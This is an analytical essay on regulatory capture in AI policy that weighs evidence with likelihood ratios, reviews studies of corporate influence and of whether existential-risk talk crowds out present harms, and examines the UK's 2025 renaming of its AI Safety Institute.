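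Evidence of capture has to be weighed against a specific rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman imagine that the police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger to A, but much weaker if the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have taken the glove and left it there. Similarly, it is hard to say how surprising a piece of evidence would be if an agenda "wasn't captured", because that could mean that the body learned something, obeyed a minister or made a mistake.

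They also advise treating testimony as evidence that someone said something, not as proof that it is true. A director whose agenda was captured would probably deny it, and so would an honest director, so a denial is almost useless as evidence. A director's private admission is much stronger evidence, since an honest director would have little reason to make one. An accusation from someone whose project lost its funding falls in between. The accuser may have seen what happened, but people who lose out are also more likely to call a process captured, as Yackee argues in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (2022).

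### A worked example

Suppose a testing institute ends its programme on loss of control and starts helping small businesses adopt AI, soon after a cloud computing company becomes its main partner. Assume for simplicity that everyone agrees the old programme was the justified priority. Then either the company's power caused the change, which would be capture, or the institute sincerely but mistakenly judged the new work to be better and would have switched anyway.

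We have no good reason to favour either explanation, so we can start from even odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratios here are illustrative.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of capture | Probability of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The institute did no new risk assessment | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| It adopted the company's text | 3 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
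| Its staff had proposed the same change a year earlier | 1/6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A letter made the company's money conditional on the change | 10 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The staff's earlier proposal is six times more likely if the institute changed its mind honestly than if it was captured, so its ratio is below 1. A critic who stopped looking after finding the borrowed text would have been 86% confident of capture, and the staff's proposal would have brought that back to 50%. The evidence can be considered in any order, but leaving out the evidence on one side changes the result.

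Fairfield and Charman suggest measuring the weight of evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The letter's ratio of 10 is then 10 decibels. They would call evidence decisive at around 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, so even this letter falls well short of their standard.

#### When the evidence isn't independent

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given each explanation. If we assume that the institute was captured, or that it was honest, learning one of these facts should not change how likely the others are. This is often false. If the institute had only two weeks to write its new plan, haste could explain both why it skipped the assessment and why it used the company's text. Once we know it skipped the assessment, the borrowed text is less surprising even for an honest institute, so its ratio might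 be 1.5 instead of 3. The final odds of capture would then be 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

The letter and the staff's proposal may also be connected. If the company knew the staff already wanted the change, it might have attached the condition because it was sure they would accept. If this lowers the letter's ratio from 10 to 4, the odds fall further, to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

A connection can also make capture more likely. If the staff had proposed the change only after hearing what the company would pay for, their proposal would be weak evidence of what they would have wanted otherwise. If we give it a ratio of 1 instead of 1/6 and keep the other original figures, the odds of capture rise to 60 to 1, a probability of 98%.

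If two newspapers report the same letter and we count it twice, we get odds of 100 to 1, although we have learned hardly anything from the second newspaper. Fairfield and Charman avoid this by judging each piece of evidence in light of everything already counted. They warn that using different sources doesn't guarantee independence, because an interviewee may be repeating a news story.

#### Other explanations

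The 91% figure also holds only if we haven't missed an explanation. The US Minerals Management Service, which supervised offshore drilling, became a standard example of capture after the 2010 Gulf oil spill. According to Moss and Carpenter, Christopher Carrigan studied the agency and found that the industry did have influence, but that voters and elected legislators had also pushed the agency in a pro-industry direction and given it potentially conflicting aims.

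Our institute may likewise have been following a new government's instructions. If this explanation was initially as likely as each of the other two, and all the evidence together is half as probable under it as under capture, the weights are 10 for capture, 5 for the government's instructions and 1 for an honest judgement by the institute. The probability of capture then falls from 91% to about 63%.

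More than one explanation can be true at once, as Collier acknowledges in a later addendum. The company and the government may both have pushed for the change. Fairfield and Charman would compare combinations such as "mostly the company", "mostly the government" and "both about equally". This is more accurate, but it requires judging more probabilities that nobody can measure.

They accept that all such numbers are partly arbitrary and recommend checking how much the answer depends on them. With the other figures in the table unchanged, a ratio of 3 for the letter would make capture 75% likely, and a ratio of 30 would make it 97% likely. The numbers are useful mainly because they help people find out where they disagree. One person may think that funders send letters like this all the time, which the two sides can check by looking at what the company wrote to its other grantees. Another may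 accept the 91% probability that the company caused the change but reject the assumption that loss of control was the justified priority.

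## What have studies of capture in AI policy shown?

Researchers began studying capture in AI policy only recently, and nearly all of them have looked at companies. They have described in some detail why companies can shape AI rules in their favor and how they try to. They have learned much less about whether priorities have shifted away from the public interest and, if so, whether companies caused a significant part of that shift.

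### Why AI rules are exposed to capture

Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), whose abstract the Longterm Wiki reproduces, that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Researchers, politicians and the public support safety rules, so a company that wants a rule for selfish reasons can find many sincere allies. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in an old theory about bootleggers and Baptists. Both groups liked laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the laws shut their legal competitors. The theory explains how honest campaigners could help a company capture a rule, but it isn't evidence that any company has done so.

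*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews held in early 2024 with experts on AI policy, mainly in the United States. Only three interviewees discussed the use of regulation to affect competition. One of them, an economist, doubted that AI companies need rules to keep rivals out when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

The interviewees worried more about companies' knowledge and connections. OpenAI, for example, had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, which made it harder for officials to judge the system for themselves. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. This suggests that Microsoft had good access, but it doesn't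 show that the company changed any law.

### What companies do to influence policy

Wei and colleagues showed their interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes lobbying and private dinners, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies shape research by funding it, came up in 10.

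Some of the agenda-setting concerned which harms officials worry about. An expert at a British think tank said that companies could host workshops for policymakers to frame which risks matter. An AI ethics researcher thought that the attention on text and image generators had let companies avoid questions about police and military uses. These accounts describe what companies did, but the interviews were anonymous, so nobody else can ask the interviewees which workshops or officials they had in mind.

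In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) instead examined companies' public statements. They started from the legal scholar Tim Wu's observation that people can design software to make a law less burdensome to obey, as the makers of file-sharing networks did with copyright. A messaging service that encrypts messages so that even the company can't read them may likewise avoid burdensome police demands.

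Yew and Judge argue that companies can also use safety research to influence laws that don't exist yet. In 2024, when California was considering a bill on catastrophic harms from AI, Anthropic said the science of evaluating models was still young, which it called "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, OpenAI had suggested that governments focus on improving such evaluations.

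These statements show companies making arguments that suited them, but the arguments may also have been right. A law that requires unreliable tests could achieve very little, and an honest company might have said so as well as a selfish one. Yew and Judge don't claim that the technologies fail to protect people. They also find that companies use the language of privacy and fairness in much the same way. If so, a company's talk of safety is poor evidence that it wants catastrophic risk at the top of the agenda, since talk of present harms can serve its interests too.

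The most extensive catalogue of tactics comes from Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026). They list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicting involvement, such as officials owning shares in companies they oversee
- market influence, such as a dominant company dictating technical standards
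- elusion of the law, such as disregarding privacy rules
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research.

They then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence over knowledge and debate, and elusion of the law. Nearly half the articles also contained a narrative that could be used to justify capture. The most frequent narrative was that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15%) and appeals to the national interest.

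Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The 249 instances are reports of conduct that might contribute to capture, and some aren't attempts to influence policy at all. For example, a company that breaks copyright law may only be hoping that nobody sues. The categories can also cover opposite behaviour, such as exaggerating what models can do ("hyping") and playing down their dangers ("undermining risks"). Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but the counts alone don't support that, though there may be other grounds for it.

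Public comments on proposed rules are a more direct record of what companies tell regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines information capture, in which an industry gains control by supplying technical information in such volume and complexity that others can't keep up. The study collected 2,664 comments that people and organisations sent to American federal agencies about 40 AI proposals and requests for information.

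Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of the 779 who could be compared accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Those 38 included thirteen civil society organisations and ten businesses, so the habit wasn't limited to industry.

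Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. But they adjusted for length, and information capture is partly a worry about volume. A company that sends 80 pages could overwhelm a small agency even if it cites few sources on each page. They also left out supplementary attachments, such as research papers. A company describing its own unpublished tests may have nothing to cite, although the agency may depend on that information more than on any journal article.

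### How the choice of articles and experts affects the counts

Of the 100 articles Birhane and colleagues studied, 25 came from a private forum where researchers had shared a collection specifically about regulation and capture, and 75 came from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of sources. The low Reuters figure doesn't show that lobbying is rare, because most lobbying happens in private and a news agency mainly reports public events.

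The team searched for Reuters articles around the dates of three AI summits and kept only those with certain words in their titles, including "OpenAI", "Musk", "Google" and "antitrust". The resulting sample isn't random and favours stories about large companies in legal trouble, which may partly explain why elusion of the law was so common. The list of title words didn't name any foundation, trade union or campaign group.

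The counts also depend on who did the labelling. Two members of the team read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. For instance, one of them saw economic coercion of government in a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up, and the other didn't. The team dropped that label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Such discussion can correct mistakes, but we don't know whether a different team would have reached similar totals.

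Around the Bletchley and Seoul summits, the average Reuters article described about two mechanisms of capture, compared with about three around the Paris summit. Companies may have become more active, or Reuters may have changed what it covered. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that changes in reporting could affect their results.

Wei and colleagues found their interviewees partly through web searches and people they knew. They looked for a range of political views, but didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Company lobbyists might have defended their industry, but they could also have said which of their efforts failed. Showing interviewees a list of mechanisms probably affected the answers too, since recognising a tactic is easier than recalling one. The figure of 15 out of 17 shows that most of these experts had agenda-setting in mind,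 but it doesn't measure how often companies attempt it or how often it works.

Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals. This is reasonable in a study of citations, because short comments seldom cite anything, but the remaining sample provides little evidence of what the wider public asked for.

### Did priorities change, and did companies cause it?

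The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried most that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, and rules that move duties from a model's developers to the businesses that use it. They also worried about regulation that over-emphasises some policy goals at the expense of others, which is the closest of their outcomes to agenda capture. For example, a government might promote innovation and neglect the rights of people harmed by AI systems.

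But the interviewees differed on what the goals of AI regulation should be, and suggested 14. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Even "harm" could mean anything from a biased hiring tool to human extinction. Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, although many were uneasy about the industry's influence. The study therefore identifies shifts that would be worrying but does not establish that any had happened.

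The other studies don't establish a shift either. Metcalf explains how one could come about, as do Yew and Judge. Birhane and colleagues cite a claim that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice weakened its protection of human rights, but they did not themselves compare the drafts. Tran and colleagues had no outcome to study, because many of the proposals in their sample had not led to regulation. Because none of these studies observed a shift, none could test whether companies had caused one.

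Research on other American regulation shows that getting an agency's attention does not always mean influencing its rules. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, perhaps to protect their decisions in court. Other researchers have found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but some large computational studies have found only weak links between what commenters requested and what the rules contained.

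### What a better study would do

A more informative study would compare successive drafts of a policy with the submissions interest groups made before each one. For every request, researchers would record who made it and when, whether the drafters adopted it in the next draft, and what reasons they gave. Researchers would have to include failed requests, since almost any group looks powerful if we count only its successes. The people judging whether a request was adopted should not know who made it.

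Suppose companies made 100 requests and got 40 of them, while campaign groups made 100 and got 20. The companies may have succeeded more often because they asked for smaller changes or offered better evidence, so the researchers should compare requests that were similar in both respects. If companies then succeeded 30% of the time and campaign groups 28%, most of the original gap probably had little to do with who was asking. If the rates were 40% and 15%, the companies' identity probably mattered.

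Cases in which different groups asked for the same thing would be even more useful. If the drafters refused a request from a small charity but accepted the same request from a major company a month later, with no new evidence or argument, the merits of the request would not explain the change. The drafters might still have had a legitimate reason, such as learning that the idea had wider support, so the researchers would need to interview them or read their notes.

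Comparing drafts would miss anything settled before the first one. An interviewee at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that this stage was potentially the most important, because it fixes what a draft law looks like. If officials already know what a powerful company wants, they may write it into the first draft, and a comparison with later drafts will show no change. Researchers would also need early outlines, emails and records of meetings. Freedom of information requests can help, and Tran and colleagues used them to seek comments that agencies had not made public.

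The study should also cover foundations, governments and campaign groups. Wei and colleagues deliberately limited their study to corporate influence, and Birhane and colleagues designed their categories around industry, so neither study could show whether philanthropic money had moved an agenda towards catastrophic risk or whether a host government had moved it away. The researchers should state their public-interest standard before they see the results.

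## Does attention to one kind of AI risk come at the expense of another?

Both accusations of capture assume that attention to one kind of risk takes attention from another. Critics of catastrophic-risk advocates say that talk of extinction took time and money away from present harms, while critics of the Paris summit say that discussion of inclusion and sustainability displaced discussion of loss of control. If the concerns don't compete, neither side has lost much to the other. Most of the research so far is about the first claim.

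### The distraction argument

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms appears mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, which rarely spell out the steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
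- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows logically, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

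For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the alarm and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they have been in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. Google, for example, took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic harms.

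Some of these replies are weak. Google's response to an embarrassing product is little evidence of what its lobbyists say to officials. A bill uses up legislators' time even if the governor later vetoes it, so the veto doesn't show that the bill took no attention away from present harms. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. But the paper concedes that some distraction is possible, because the two concerns sometimes call for different measures. People worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

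The argument would be stronger if it dropped the claim about investment and focused on access. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Swoboda and colleagues summarise, complained that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and regulation. Writing in *Scientific American* the same year, Hanna and Bender argued that policy should build on sound research, but that too much AI research comes from corporate labs or academic groups with heavy industry funding. Officials have limited time, and they learn what is urgent partly from the people they meet. If those people mostly warn about future systems, officials may spend their time on rules for future systems, which cost companies less than rules for the products they sell now. Present harms could then get less attention even if everyone still cared about them.

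Swoboda and colleagues reply that this would be a risky strategy for a company, since alarming people about AI tends to increase demand for regulation now. That is a good reason to doubt that companies planned the distraction, but it could happen without a plan.

### Three experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less worried about present harms. The experiments took place in 2024 and included 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

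Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. They then worried that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

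The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
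| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
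| Likelihood of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more capable of causing present harms too. In the third experiment, participants in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal to them in impact.

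Only the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it, but the unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small fall remains possible. The third experiment also differed from the second in having no British participants and in asking people to rate every statement instead of only one of each kind.

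The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Even this more careful conclusion applies only to how people feel after reading five headlines. Years of news coverage might affect them differently. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose among them. The experiments didn't measure legislatures' time, institutes' staff or funders' money, which the critics say have been diverted from present harms.

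### Searches, news and government documents

People can stay worried about a problem while paying less attention to it. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) studied the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to the virus and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry less about the climate. British research described in The Psychologist similarly found that tweets about climate change fell during the pandemic, although concern seemed to hold up. News about AI and extinction has never dominated life as the pandemic did, so any similar effect is probably much smaller, though the experiments on concern can't rule it out.

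Funding can also diverge from attention. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) tracked American policymaking over half a century and found that federal budgets for fighting crime kept growing through the 1990s, after the public and the press had lost interest. Earlier concern had created agencies and programmes that still needed funding. An issue may therefore remain well funded after it leaves the headlines, or have no money when it first reaches them.

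In 2023, Grunewald looked for signs in searches, funding and policy that existential risk was displacing other AI concerns, and Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on that early check. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had mostly held steady or grown since existential risk became big news that spring. Foundations were still funding AI ethics organisations. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers.

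This is some evidence against a large, immediate loss, but ChatGPT had raised interest in almost everything to do with AI. Present harms could have gained attention from that and still received less than they would have without the talk of extinction. Foundations take months to approve grants, so many of their 2023 decisions may have been under way before the news changed. The executive order was also long enough to cover many concerns at once. The Bletchley summit is evidence for such a loss, because it concentrated on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, much as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution.

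A later, larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used a language model to classify the harms in 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51% of the articles covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, 33% covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination, and only 7% covered existential risks. The shares for all six categories add up to about 115%, so some articles must have covered more than one kind of risk.

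Given those figures, existential risk is unlikely to have crowded present harms out of the news over the whole period. But an average over nearly three years could hide a few months in which it did, and those may have been the months when governments were deciding what to do. The count also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item that few people read.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on government attention. It covers 684 US federal documents about AI, dated from January 2020 to January 2026, which a language model sorted by the risks they address. Privacy came up in 184 documents and discrimination in 87, but inequality and declining job quality came up in only 36. Dangerous capabilities came up in 123, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in 112, but AI pursuing its own goals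 came up in only 38. Each camp can therefore point to a concern that the government has largely ignored.

The figures include bills that never passed. They also mostly leave out general laws, such as those against discrimination, so they understate how much the government does about some present harms. They are totals for all six years, so we can't tell whether mentions of one risk fell as mentions of another rose. A year-by-year count of the same documents would be a better test, particularly if it showed how many documents dealt with both kinds of risk.

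### When concerns compete and when they help each other

Jones and Baumgartner explain that some competition is unavoidable because an institution can deal with only a few problems at a time. Legislatures partly get around this limit by giving problems to committees that work in parallel. But a major change usually needs the attention of the whole legislature or the president, so the limit still applies to the most important decisions.

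A problem can get less attention than it deserves even if no one used power to keep it off the agenda. Jones and Baumgartner observe that people tend to blame political influence for such mismatches, when limited agenda space could cause them on its own. Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs evidence beyond the neglect itself.

The total space on an agenda can also change. The number of hearings in the US Congress rose rapidly from the late 1960s to the late 1970s, stayed roughly level until the mid-1990s and then fell sharply when Republicans took control of both houses. Two concerns can both gain attention when an agenda grows or both lose it when the agenda shrinks.

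An agenda is zero-sum when one concern can gain only if another loses. This is clearest for an institute with a fixed number of staff, because an hour spent testing a model for deception can't also go to testing it for bias. A summit communiqué is less strictly zero-sum. Negotiators can add a paragraph on access without deleting one on loss of control, but there is only one opening paragraph, and leaders have limited time to argue about the text. If a government sets aside time for one AI bill per session, a narrow bill on either concern will shut out the other. A broad bill could cover both, though it would probably take longer to pass and would face the opponents of each.

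Work on one AI risk helps with another when both need the same expensive resource. Suppose it costs 10 units to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, and another 2 for each kind of incident it handles. Separate systems for discrimination and for loss of control would cost 24 units, but a joint system would cost 14. A regulator with a budget of 20 units could therefore cover both risks only with a joint system.

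Liability law can work in a similar way. A rule that makes developers pay for the harm they cause gives them a reason to prevent both biased hiring tools and disasters. It works less well for disasters because a company can't pay out more than it owns, so people worried about them will still want other rules.

Two camps concerned with different AI risks could be right to campaign together for a testing institute and then find themselves competing over what it does. Both benefit when the institute gains access to unreleased models, buys computing power and hires people who can design good tests. Once it has done that and its budget stops growing, they have to share the testers' time.

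### What a claim of displacement has to show

Suppose a legislature held 20 hearings on AI last year, 15 of them on present harms. This year it holds 50, of which 25 are on present harms. Their share has fallen from 75% to 50%, but they have ten more hearings. We can't tell from the shares alone whether alarm about catastrophe has drawn attention away from present harms. They may have received less attention because of it, if there would otherwise have been 35 hearings on them. But they may have received more if the alarm is the reason the legislature became so interested in AI.

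To establish displacement, a critic should name the resource and show that there wasn't enough of it for both concerns. The critic should then show that one concern received less than it otherwise would have because the other gained. The loss may have a different cause, such as a government that wants lighter rules and cuts its work on both bias and catastrophe. The critic should also check whether another body has taken over the lost work.

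The campaigners who objected to the Bletchley summit would find some of this difficult, because it was the first summit in its series and present harms had no earlier place on the agenda to lose. They would have to show that ministers would otherwise have devoted those two days, or the money and staff that followed, to those harms. Evidence that officials postponed a planned programme on workers' rights to prepare for the summit would help. Hoes and Gilardi's results wouldn't refute such evidence, because ministers can neglect a problem that still worries the public.

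Critics of the Paris summit can compare its declaration with those from Bletchley and Seoul. The comparison can show that catastrophic risk received less space, but not that inclusion and sustainability displaced it. If the hosts had already decided to say little about catastrophic risk, it would have received less space even if nobody had proposed other topics. The critics would need drafts or negotiators' accounts showing that material on catastrophic risk was cut to make room for inclusion and sustainability.

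The same reasoning applies to money. If a foundation moves a grant from an AI ethics group to a catastrophic-risk group, the first group loses what the second gains. But if a donor who would otherwise have paid for malaria nets gives $10 million to research on loss of control, AI ethics groups have not lost any of that donor's money. They could still lose indirectly if the newly funded researchers won public grants or took up officials' time that would otherwise have gone to the ethics groups.

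## What changed when the UK and US AI safety institutes were renamed?

Unlike the Bletchley summit, the British and American AI safety institutes had an earlier agenda to lose. Rishi Sunak's government and the Biden administration created them to test advanced AI models, and each institute began with a public statement of purpose. In 2025 new governments removed the word "safety" from both names. Critics can therefore compare what the governments wanted from each institute before and after the change, and see what has happened to the institutes since.

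### What Britain dropped and what it kept

When Sunak launched the British institute in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle said its work "won't change", but his department said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

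Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle also cited a warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that Britain could not "afford to ignore" such risks.

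Britain kept misuse and loss of control on the institute's agenda and gave more attention to two present harms, fraud and child sexual abuse. It dropped bias from the agenda, so people who worry about discrimination lost the most, and Kyle said nothing about misinformation. These changes are roughly the opposite of what critics of the Paris summit complained about that same week.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the renamed UK institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact worried that decisions about what data AI companies use for training would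 fall to the largest internet platforms.

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, had a different complaint. She noted that AI companies were bringing their models into defence and national security work even though the models have security weaknesses and attackers may be able to extract sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that the UK institute might investigate this. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to the approval of systems that weren't ready, and she wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. Someone could agree with Kyle that security should come first and still share this concern.

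### Did the institute's priorities stay the same?

In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's remit, which named bias. But Kyle worded his next sentence carefully, saying that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. This could be true even if a tenth of the staff had been studying bias, so Kyle may have been right about the main priorities while also announcing a real cut to a small programme.

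He also justified the change to Onwurah by citing a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities that matter most to national security. If the priorities had always been the same, there would have been no change to justify. Most likely the institute already spent most of its effort on severe risks, and ministers wanted it to put still more into security and stop some of its other work.

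A proper check would compare the shares of the institute's staff, money and published studies that went to bias, misinformation and loss of control before and after February 2025. Kyle gave no such figures in the letter or the statement. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the American body's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. That makes it unlikely that Britain renamed the institute as a first step towards closing it, but it doesn't show how the money moved between subjects.

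There is better evidence that work on frontier models continued. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), citing Politico, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The request would have made little sense unless the institute was still testing the newest models nineteen months after it was renamed. But we can't tell from it what those tests covered, or whether the institute still looked for bias. Kyle's claim of continuity therefore has some support for catastrophic risk, but almost none for the whole 2023 remit.

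### Why did Britain make the change?

If AI had become more useful to hackers and weapon makers, that was a good reason to do more work on those risks. Kyle said the trend covered the 18 months before the change, so the timing fits. But a rise in cyber risk would justify cutting work on bias only if the institute couldn't do both and the security work would prevent more harm, and Kyle didn't argue this.

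He argued instead that his department was already dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for discrimination. Leaving a problem to another team can be sensible, but these programmes may not be an adequate replacement. The institute's testers could examine some models before their public release, and Kyle didn't say that anyone working on the Challenge could. He also told Onwurah that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, but cited no survey or consultation.

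Perhaps Britain wanted to please the new Trump administration. It announced the change the same week it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Kyle also made a point of saying that the institute wouldn't work on freedom of speech, though Sunak had not listed that as one of its subjects. In his statement to Parliament, he praised American companies for having "led the way in taking security risks seriously".

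Other facts fit this explanation less well. The Americans didn't change their institute until June, so Kyle couldn't have been copying them, although he could have guessed what they would like. He also kept loss of control on the agenda and promised to test all models, wherever they came from. If his main aim had been to please Washington, he might have offered to exempt American models from testing.

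Documents could settle much of this. If officials had proposed the same cut to bias work before Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, pressure from his administration could hardly have caused it. A message from an American official asking for the cut would be nearly conclusive evidence of pressure. Without either kind of document, the same week's decision on the Paris declaration is only weak evidence of it, since a government that sincerely cared most about security could have made both choices.

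The dispute of September 2026 does show that Washington can put pressure on the institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American explanation for requesting a US review first was "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Anthropic could refuse both times because the institute could not compel companies to hand over their models. The administration withdrew its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph.

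A testing institute can't do much without models to test, so a threat to withhold them would be serious whether it came from the White House or a company. This supports Khlaaf's concern about independence, but it doesn't show that anyone made such a threat in February 2025, when Trump had been in office for less than a month.

Alternatively, Kyle may have used the word "security" to protect work his colleagues might otherwise have seen as an obstacle to growth. His government had started the year by promising to make Britain a world leader in AI, and Kyle told Parliament that none of the promised prosperity was possible unless Britain could mitigate the risks. This would explain why he kept the research on loss of control and insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. It doesn't explain the cut to bias work unless ministers thought bias was the topic most likely to attract political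 attacks.

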